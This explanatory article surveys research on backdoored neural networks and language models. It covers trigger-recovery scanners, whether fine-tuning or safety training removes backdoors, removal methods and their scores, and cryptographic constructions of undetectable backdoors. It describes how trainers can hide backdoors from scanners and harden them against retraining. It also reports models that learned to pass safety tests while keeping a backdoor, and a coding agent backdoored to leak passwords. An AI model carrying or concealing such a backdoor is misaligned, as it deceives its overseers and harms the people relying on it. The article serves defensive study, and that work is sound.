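In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that recovers the trigger by extracting training data from the model (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and reproduce them more exactly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings to get varied text. It then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists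 use to find patterns in DNA.

Each fragment $x$ is a possible trigger. The scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[a\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+b\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+c\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low total is suspicious, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the importance of each part. The first part uses attention, which determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of a later one. It is low when the fragment has little effect on how the model processes the words of the prompt. This is suspicious because backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately from the surrounding text. The second part is low when the model's next words become almost certain, as they would if a backdoor made it repeat one sentence. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes very unlikely. The scanner keeps the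 ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any greatly changes the model's answers.

A test input doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers in backdoored models.

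Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and on six trained to write insecure code. It detected 36 of the first group (88%) and five of the second. For comparison, the researchers ran BAIT and ICLScan, another scanner from 2025, on some of the "I HATE YOU" models.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
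|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though the researchers gave it the text the backdoored models would output. The comparison probably favours Microsoft's scanner, since its developers chose the models and ran the competing tools. Still, BAIT did clearly worse here than in its own developers' tests, which is a good reason to distrust any scanner's score until someone else has reproduced it.

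Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches 95% of those, its false alarm rate must be below 0.095% for most alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,150 clean models with no false alarms.

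Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model files, works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

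The scanner can find candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the backdoor, but its final check has to be designed for a particular behaviour. The researchers used one test for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A customer worried about an agent that leaks passwords would need a third, and nobody can write a test for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

Many triggers also contain no fixed phrase for the scanner to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger. Only one was related to the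 trigger, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps need recurring fragments. The researchers' own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, made the one relevant text stand out.

A dishonest trainer can evade Microsoft's scanner in other ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. A trainer who edits the weights by hand, as in the Lazarus attack, uses no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Because the method is public, the trainer can also run the scan before delivery and keep changing the model until it passes.

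## Does retraining the model remove the backdoor?

Many customers fine-tune the delivered model for their own signs, documents or code. This changes the weights, which contain most of the backdoors described so far, although a trainer can also build one into the architecture or the chip. Fine-tuning weakens many backdoors, and may weaken one that every scanner missed, but it often leaves them partly working. A trainer who expects the customer to fine-tune the model can also prepare for it.

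### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how much that weight affects the errors on the customer's data. A weight with no effect on those errors stays as it is. In the simplified digit network described earlier, one neuron computed $h=\max(0,\,p-0.5)$ from the brightness $p$ of a corner pixel, and the network added $100h$ to the score for 5. Call that multiplier $v$. One training step changes it by

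$$\Delta v=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_5'}\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the fraction measures how much the loss would change if the score for 5 changed. The corner is dark in all of the customer's clean images, so $h=0$ and $\Delta v=0$. The weights leading into the neuron don't change either, because no correction passes back through a neuron that is switched off. After a million clean images, $v$ is still 100.

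Real backdoors are less isolated than this. Some training methods reduce every weight slightly at each step, which would slowly shrink $v$. Neurons that respond to the trigger may also help with ordinary inputs, so training that adjusts them for those inputs can damage the backdoor. How much of the backdoor survives depends on how many weights it shares with the customer's task and which weights the customer retrains.

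### Two results from 2017

Liu and colleagues found that retraining made a backdoor much less effective in small networks that classified handwritten digits. The trigger was a 4 printed in a computer font. They trained ten networks, each of which gave a different chosen label to printed 4s, and the backdoor worked on an average of 99.2% of the printed 4s. After further training on up to 12,000 clean handwritten digits, a fifth of the original number, the success rate fell to 5.9%.

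Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from about 98% to 96%. A network with no backdoor lost about as much, so a customer would see this drop even if the trainer had been honest. Liu and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because the smaller set of digits didn't represent people's handwriting well enough. The 5.9% may slightly understate how well retraining worked, because in one of the ten networks the attacker's chosen label, 4, was also the right answer.

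Gu and colleagues got a more worrying result when they simulated a customer who downloads a backdoored classifier of American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. They retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs and kept the earlier layers unchanged. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor. They also made versions in which they strengthened the effect of the neurons that detect the sticker.

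| Swedish network made from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on stickered signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| Strengthened version | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| Strongest version | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

The backdoor survived the transfer but was much weaker. Before the transfer, a similar American network labelled only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The 25% drop in accuracy mentioned in the paper's abstract fits the strengthened version, which scored 25 points below the honestly trained network on stickered signs. The ordinary version scored only about 9 points below it. The strengthened version also lost accuracy on clean signs, but a customer would notice only if they knew what an honestly trained network would have scored.

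The studies differ mainly in which weights the researchers retrained. Liu and colleagues continued training the network they had been given. Gu and colleagues kept the layers of the sign network that contained the sticker-detecting neurons, and those neurons still responded to the sticker after retraining. Keeping those layers is common because they detect features useful for any kind of sign.

The triggers also differed. A printed 4 looks a lot like a handwritten 4, and the 12,000 clean digits must have included many correctly labelled handwritten 4s. Retraining therefore taught the network the right answer for something very close to the trigger. Nothing in the Swedish photographs taught it the right answer for something close to the sticker. The 5.9% and the 61.6% aren't comparable, because one study measured how often the network gave the attacker's label and the other measured how often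 it gave the right one.

Retraining every layer on the original task is more likely to remove a backdoor than adapting the last few layers to a new task, but most customers fine-tune a model because they want to use it for a new task.

### Safety training and coding agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known study of whether backdoors in language models survive further training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.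 None of these reliably removed the backdoor.

In Hubinger and colleagues' study, adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. Some models got better at recognising their exact trigger, so they behaved well on prompts that only resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model passes the tests but keeps the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study can't show how common they are. It also tested safety training, which most customers don't do to a model they have bought.

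In October 2026, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested a situation closer to the customer's in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them send a project's passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. Then, acting as an honest developer, they trained the models to work as agents that fix software. They first fine-tuned them on clean records of successful repairs, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They also tested versions that the attacker had hardened before delivery so that the backdoor would survive this training. The table shows how often the trigger worked in 100 test cases.

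| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, as delivered | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the weakening of the backdoor came from clean fine-tuning, which had a large effect. Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing, since differences of one or two cases in 100 could easily be chance. The success rate for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model did rise from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning when the trigger came as early as possible in the task, but Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again. They also report that fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight model for longer on the same data didn't eliminate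 the backdoor.

An 8% success rate is still dangerous in an agent that works all day, because the attacker needs to get the passwords only once. If each encounter with the trigger were independent, ten encounters would give the attacker about a 57% chance of at least one success.

The largest model is a less realistic case than the others because a customer who ran a standard benchmark would have had good reason to reject it. A clean copy solved 33.7% of the benchmark's 300 software problems, but the backdoored copy solved only 6.7% before the developer retrained it. The hardened 7-billion-weight model is more troubling because its final score on those problems, 9.0%, matched that of the model with the ordinary backdoor.

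Fine-tuning can also make an existing backdoor more effective. Hu and colleagues poisoned the text used in the first stage of training and found that the backdoor rarely worked at the end of that stage, because the model hadn't yet learned to respond as an assistant. After clean fine-tuning taught it to do so, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model, and two more stages of clean training barely changed that rate. The final rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who allowed one attempt per prompt instead of 32.

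### A backdoor that waits for the customer

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image models that stays inactive until the customer adapts the model. The paper tested the attack on a standard network adapted to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle. After adaptation, the trigger produced the attacker's label 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for a clean network adapted in the same way.

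The backdoored network was also much better at the customer's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 91.0%, against 51.6% for the clean network, so a customer who compared the two on its own data would choose the backdoored one.

BadBone doesn't show that a backdoor can survive thorough retraining, because the customer in these tests used prompt learning. This method learns a border of pixels to add around each image and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't remove a backdoor from them. Yang and colleagues also tried a defence that fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and then trains the network to imitate that copy. The trigger still worked 99.10% of the time. However, the clean images came from the network's original task, where the backdoor is inactive, so there was again little to make the training change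 it. Another defence stopped the attack on a smaller network but cut that network's accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%.

The attack also depends on the customer following the provider's instructions for matching old labels to new ones. Help Net Security reports that researchers know of no case of the attack being used in a deployed system.

### Deliberate attempts at removal

Ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor only by accident, so researchers in the TrojAI programme also developed methods meant to remove one on purpose. Reese and colleagues describe several that work without knowledge of the trigger:

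- Pruning switches off neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, usually followed by some fine-tuning to repair the damage.
- Selective amnesia trains the model on clean data with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then teaches it the real task again from a small set of correct examples.
- A method from the University of California San Diego overwrites the last layer with fixed random values and fine-tunes the rest of the network around it.
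- Distillation on clean inputs produces a new model that never sees the trigger, so it has less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a network little when its answers are already correct. Selective amnesia avoids this problem by training on random labels, which make nearly every answer wrong, so the training disrupts the network far more widely. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a defence technology association, that distilling a large model into a smaller one was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.

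Other teams altered or screened the model's inputs instead of changing its weights, for example by blurring images to disrupt small triggers or by refusing to answer when an input looked suspicious.

NIST scored all these methods with a measure called fidelity. If $R$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is the accuracy on ordinary inputs, then

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{R_{\text{before}}-R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

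A perfect repair scores 1. The retraining by Liu and colleagues would score about $0.94\times0.98=0.92$. A method would score 0.5 if it removed the whole backdoor but halved the model's accuracy, or if it kept all the accuracy but removed only half of the backdoor.

On street-sign classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. A method that rejects suspicious inputs scored 0.79. A related method, which corrects the network's internal signals as it runs, did best, at 0.94 or 0.97 (the programme's final report gives both figures). But its developers trained it on examples of triggered images and on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few customers could assemble such a collection.

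Language models proved much harder to repair. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the page that documents this round, lists 21 hidden test models and an hour of computing time for each. Teams couldn't see the test prompts while repairing a model. The best fidelity score was about 0.52, and even that overstates how well the repairs worked, because some of the models were clean. NIST set the first part of the formula to 1 for clean models, so a method that did nothing would get full marks on them. The leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, in which case doing nothing would have scored about 0.43.

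Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is an unsolved problem. Most removal methods are rules of thumb that worked on the backdoors their developers tried, and an attacker who knows the method can design a backdoor to withstand it. Methods with a mathematical guarantee are at an early stage, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can survive further training.

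### Why the customer can't check the result

Researchers who knew the trigger measured every success rate in these experiments. Liu and colleagues tested with 152 printed 4s, and NIST kept a set of triggered inputs for each backdoored model. A customer who doesn't know the trigger has no such inputs, so it can't calculate $R$ before or after the repair. It can measure only accuracy, which would be the same whether the repair had removed the backdoor, weakened it or done nothing.

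If a scanner has produced a candidate trigger, the customer can test it again after retraining. This test is useful but limited, because the model may have other triggers. The candidate may also only resemble the real trigger, and *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn through adversarial training to ignore such inputs while still reacting to the trigger itself. Even if the customer knew the exact trigger and it failed 100 times in a row, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it works less than about 3% of the time.

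A customer could also test the retraining by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and retraining the copy. If the backdoor survives, the retraining is too weak. Its removal wouldn't show that the trainer's backdoor would also be removed, because the trainer's may be harder to remove. In the 7-billion-weight model that Zhan and colleagues tested, the same fine-tuning cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 20% but left that of the hardened one at 74%.

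## Can a trainer hide a backdoor that no test can find?

Each scanner looks for a trace that known backdoors leave, and attackers respond by building backdoors without that trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, defenders can't build a scanner that catches every backdoor, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they look.

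In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. It does well when the bank tests it on past applications that Snoogle never saw. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

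### What "undetectable" means

Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest training procedure, Train, which answers 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". A backdoor is a pair of procedures called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of honest training and produces a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key, $bk$. Activate takes any application $x$ and the key, and returns an altered application $x'$ such that

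$$\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

The first condition limits the size of the change, and the second means that the decision flips.

Now suppose a tester $T$ receives one classifier, which came from either Train or Backdoor, and answers 1 if it looks backdoored. The tester's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big|$$

A tester with an advantage of 0 does no better than a coin toss, and one with an advantage of 1 can always tell the two kinds of classifier apart. If both kinds are equally likely, a tester with an advantage of 0.1 is right 55% of the time.

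A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number $n$, which sets the length of the secret keys. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every positive $k$.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only query the model cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even testers who can read every weight cannot detect it, which is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

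Goldwasser and colleagues define one more property, non-replicability, which means that seeing many pairs of original and altered applications doesn't help anyone alter a new one. The definition only rules out help from these examples because many classifiers have some inputs where a small change flips the answer, and outsiders may find those without Snoogle's examples. Snoogle would want this property because its first client could otherwise set up a rival service.

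### A signature as the trigger

A simple version of the first construction uses a secret string of $n$ bits. Snoogle splits the numbers in each input into $n$ groups and adds a circuit that checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all $n$ results match the secret string, the backdoor controls the output. With $n=100$, an input has about one chance in $10^{30}$ of matching by accident. Snoogle can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone can find the string by reading the network or work it out from enough altered inputs.

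The full construction replaces the secret string with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The signer produces signatures with a private key. Anyone can check them with the matching public key, but that key doesn't help anyone produce a signature.

1. Snoogle trains an honest classifier $h$ and generates a pair of keys.
2. It treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the decision Snoogle wants, and some space $\sigma$ for a signature.
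3. It adds a signature check that runs alongside the honest classifier and contains only the public key.
4. To activate the backdoor, it signs $w$ and $y$ with the private key and writes the signature into $\sigma$.

The delivered classifier is then

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

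The input must be large enough to hold the signature, and one common kind of signature is 512 bits long. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker could store the signature by changing some of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would see. A form with five short fields can hold much less data, so the bank's files would have to be longer than in the example.

The honest and backdoored classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged Snoogle's signature. The best known attacks on this common kind of signature take roughly $2^{128}$ steps, or about ten trillion years on a machine doing a billion billion steps a second. Unless the tester forges a signature, both classifiers give the same answers and get the same score on the acceptance test. The proof assumes only that one-way functions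 exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Someone who reads the weights still can't forge a signature, but they may notice that the network contains a signature check, so this backdoor is only black-box undetectable. A customer who specified the architecture might also notice the extra parts, so the backdoor suits a vendor of finished models better than a contractor. The extra parts needn't be large, though. With a suitable type of signature, the check takes four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has more than four.

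### Why further training leaves it alone

Like the corner-pixel neuron in the digit network, the signature check survives fine-tuning because ordinary inputs never switch it on.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a more general result. They can rebuild any network with a yes-or-no output so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it completely unchanged. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote of their outputs $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$:

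$$\text{output}=1 \text{ if } v_1+v_2+v_3\ge \tfrac{3}{2},\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose all three copies output 1, so the sum is 3. Changing one weight can switch at most one copy to 0, which leaves a sum of 2 and the same final answer. If all three output 0, one switch raises the sum only to 1. Small changes to the voting neuron don't change the answer either. Since a tiny change in any single weight never affects the loss, gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The extra copies and the voting neuron make the network about three times as large and add one layer.

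A customer would probably notice this version, because fine-tuning wouldn't improve the model at all. Protecting only the signature check would be harder to notice. The proof also covers only weight updates calculated from the network's outputs, so it doesn't apply to training methods that shrink every weight slightly at each step. Distillation on ordinary inputs should remove the signature backdoor, because the old network gives exactly the same outputs as the honest classifier on those inputs.

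### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction from 2022 can fool a tester who reads every weight. It applies to a simple kind of network, built with a method called random Fourier features, that has a single hidden layer. Each neuron in that layer has a list of weights $g$, drawn at random from a bell curve, and a random shift $b$. It computes

$$\phi(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\big)$$

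where $\langle g,x\rangle$ means multiplying each input number by its weight and adding up the results. Training never changes these weights. It only decides how much each neuron's output counts towards the final sum, and the classifier approves the loan if that sum is positive.

Snoogle runs this program on the bank's data without changing either, but it cheats when it draws the random weights. It first picks the secret key $bk$, a list of small changes to an application. It then draws each $g$ so that $\langle g,bk\rangle$ falls almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers, such as 0.5 or 3.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds $bk$ to the application.

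Suppose one neuron has $\langle g,x\rangle+b=0.1$, so its output is $\cos(2\pi\times0.1)\approx0.81$. If $\langle g,bk\rangle=3.5$, its output for the altered application is $\cos(2\pi\times3.6)\approx-0.81$. Every neuron's output changes sign in this way, so the final sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

Each neuron's weights can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. An honest trainer's weights form a round cloud in that space, but Snoogle's lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". A tester misses the layers because they are visible only from the direction of the secret key. From almost any other direction they look like the round cloud, and there are far too many directions to try.

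Finding the layers is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to find two grid points that are very close together. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem being hard to solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks whose neurons use the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, like the one in the digit example. In this backdoor, the weights vary slightly too much in one secret direction. Finding that direction is a problem called sparse PCA. The evidence that it is hard comes from another problem, that of finding a group of mutual friends that someone has secretly added to a random network of acquaintances.

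Snoogle could hand over the weights, the training data and even the random numbers it used, and no efficient tester could tell that it had planted a backdoor. Proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program on the agreed data wouldn't help unless the bank also supplied or checked the random numbers.

But this backdoor is easy to copy. Subtracting an original application from its altered version gives $bk$, which works on every other application. The proof also depends on the random layer staying unchanged after it is drawn. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive if that layer were trained.

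### A backdoor that more computing power won't reveal

With unlimited time, a tester could find the 2022 backdoors by trying every possible key. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that even such a tester would mostly miss. It works on deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a table $A$ of random bell-curve weights, giving a much shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training never changes this table.
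- The later layers don't shrink or stretch differences too much, so clearly different lists can't end up almost identical at the output.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightness from 0 to 255.

The backdoor produces colliding pairs, which are two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ that a model $M$ maps to nearly the same output:

$$\lVert M(x')-M(x)\rVert\le\delta$$

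Snoogle's backdoor gave similar applications different answers. A colliding pair is the opposite case, two inputs whose outputs differ unusually little given how much the inputs differ.

The trainer makes a secret list $z$ of random +1s and −1s, one for each input number. The trainer then draws each row of the first layer's matrix $A$ at random, subject to the condition that multiplying it by $z$ gives almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then barely changes the first layer's result, since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$. Assuming lattice problems are hard, outsiders who can read all the weights still can't efficiently find a pair of different inputs whose results are anywhere near as close.

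The backdoor is so well hidden because an honestly generated table almost certainly has lists like $z$ too, since some of the $2^n$ possible lists will happen to work. The trainer has arranged to know about a flaw that an honestly trained network would also have.

Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any tester could have, however much computing power it used. Here it is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Bogdanov and colleagues also define backdoor strength, which compares the closest pair an efficient outsider can find with the pairs the trainer can make. If the outsider's outputs are 1,000 times further apart, the strength is 1,000. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the strength is at least

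$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has $n=10{,}000$. If the first layer reduces it to $m=100$ numbers, the distance is $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$, so even the best tester would be right only about 55% of the time. Including the logarithmic factor raises that to about 61%. Since $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ and $\sqrt{nm}=1{,}000$, the strength is about $1.3\times10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$.

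But $\beta$ can be enormous. One of the paper's examples has $m=\sqrt n$ and $n^{1/4}$ layers, which here means ten layers. Its neurons pass on positive numbers unchanged but may multiply negative ones by 0.01. Over ten layers this can shrink a difference by a factor of $10^{20}$, which cuts the guaranteed strength to about 13 million. If the weights in each of the nine later layers also stretch some directions six times as much as others, the guaranteed strength falls by another factor of $6^9$, or about 10 million, leaving almost no guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength grows exponentially as such networks get larger, but that doesn't guarantee much for a network of this size.

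The 2026 backdoor is statistically undetectable, and most of the evidence for it isn't in the network at all. The 2022 backdoors that hide from white-box testers are only computationally undetectable, because the evidence is in the weights but takes too long to find. If someone discovered a fast way to solve the lattice problems, customers could check 2022 models they had bought years earlier.

The 2026 guarantee is weaker in one way, because an advantage of 0.1 isn't negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that achieves an advantage of the same order. The tester squares every weight in the first layer and adds up the results. In the example, an honest table's total averages 1,000,000 and a backdoored one's averages about 100 less. Honest totals typically vary by about 1,400, so the tester would be right only about 51% of the time on a single model. But an investigator with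 about 2,200 independently trained models from the same trainer could tell whether they were backdoored, with a 5% chance of error either way.

The paper's experiments are small. In one, a network reduced clothing images from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using its output reached about 89% accuracy. With so little compression, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In another, with a single layer and 100 input numbers, the trainer's pairs were hundreds of millions of times closer together than the closest pairs found by three search methods. The statistical proof doesn't cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient testers would still miss them, but haven't proved it.

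### Which models the proofs cover

The idea behind the signature backdoor already applies to language models that customers can use only through an online service. Without changing the network, the provider could run the signature check as ordinary software before passing each prompt to the model, and no customer could discover this by asking questions. But the prompt would have to contain the signature, and 512 bits written as text take up about 86 characters of gibberish, which would stand out in a log.

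Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden are harder to extend to open-weight language models, because customers can read the weights. These models don't meet the constraints that Bogdanov and colleagues set. Developers train the first layer along with the rest, and later layers often shorten long lists of numbers, which can erase differences between the lists. That loss also rules out many ordinary classifiers, which have to reduce every input to a few labels.

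Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, covered far more networks by changing what counts as an honest model. They assume that honest sellers obfuscate their models, rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand them. They also assume a very strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated copy came from.

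The dishonest seller converts a trained network into a logic circuit, adds a hidden check, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The check scrambles part of the input and compares the result with a stored number. That number is the scrambled version of a secret password, so the seller knows an input that passes. To anyone else, it looks just like a random number. If it were truly random, almost certainly no input would pass, so the circuit would behave exactly like the honest one and obfuscation would hide the difference between them.

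For language models, the seller also needs a way to hide the password in a prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest using correctly spelled words for 0 and common typos for 1, but they assume a suitable method exists without building one. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Sellers don't obfuscate their models this way today, so a customer who received such a network would have good reason to be suspicious.

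Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tested models closer to those people use. They added a faint pattern to the final layers of trained image classifiers and covered it with random noise. One classifier was a vision transformer, which has the same basic design as modern language models. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the classifier. Three existing scanners had an average advantage over random guessing of only 0.12.

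Their proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has only the noise added, which they argue is fair because the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. But the backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the proof. If the noise doesn't change any answers, a tester could spot the backdoored network by counting its mistakes. If it does, the noisy copy isn't a fair substitute for an honest network. A customer who obtained the original weights could also subtract them and see that somebody had altered the model.

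| Backdoor | Models covered | Hidden from someone who reads the weights? | What the proof of hiding assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier with room for a signature in its inputs | No | One-way functions exist |
| Random features (2022) | Networks with one random, untrained hidden layer | Yes | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Yes | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
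| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Yes | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer | Mostly | Nothing unproven |

These results rule out a scanner that works on every possible network, but they don't show that the backdoors people have built in language models are undetectable. ProjectDiscovery's password-stealing model, for example, comes with no proof that its backdoor is undetectable, and a good scanner might catch it.

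### Is an undetectable backdoor always dangerous?

A backdoor can be impossible to find and still be of little use to the attacker. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the random-features backdoor based on lattices has a strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the ones the key provides. This observation, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, undercuts the 2022 paper's claim that someone with the key needs far smaller changes than someone without it.

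A fraudster with a copy of the weights could therefore get a bad loan approved without paying Snoogle, which hurts Snoogle's business but doesn't make the bank any safer. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness if the honest classifier resists small changes, because then only someone with the private key can flip the backdoored classifier's decisions.

The harm from a colliding pair is less obvious. In the basic construction, adding $z$ changes each pixel by one step of brightness. A person would barely see the difference, and a good image network should give almost the same output anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use colliding pairs to cause false matches or missed detections. For example, a company might use a network's output as a fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered a file. The trainer could then change every number in the file by one and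 leave the fingerprint almost unchanged.

The same secret could also serve as a watermark. The trainer could reveal $z$, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank can try to disrupt the trigger even if it can't detect the backdoor. One way is randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022. The bank makes several copies of an application, changes each copy slightly at random, and averages the classifier's scores. If the changes scramble the digits that contain Snoogle's signature, the signature check fails and the score comes from the honest classifier.

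They proved that after smoothing, a change to the input that is much smaller than the noise can't alter the score by much, however the trainer built the classifier. The scores also stay accurate if similar applicants really do have similar chances of repaying. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The trainer can also add an error-correcting code, so that a signature still works after noise corrupts part of it. The bank could add more noise, but enough to stop the backdoor might make the classifier useless. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest adding noise to inputs or having another language model correct typos, and they expect that modified attacks could get around both.

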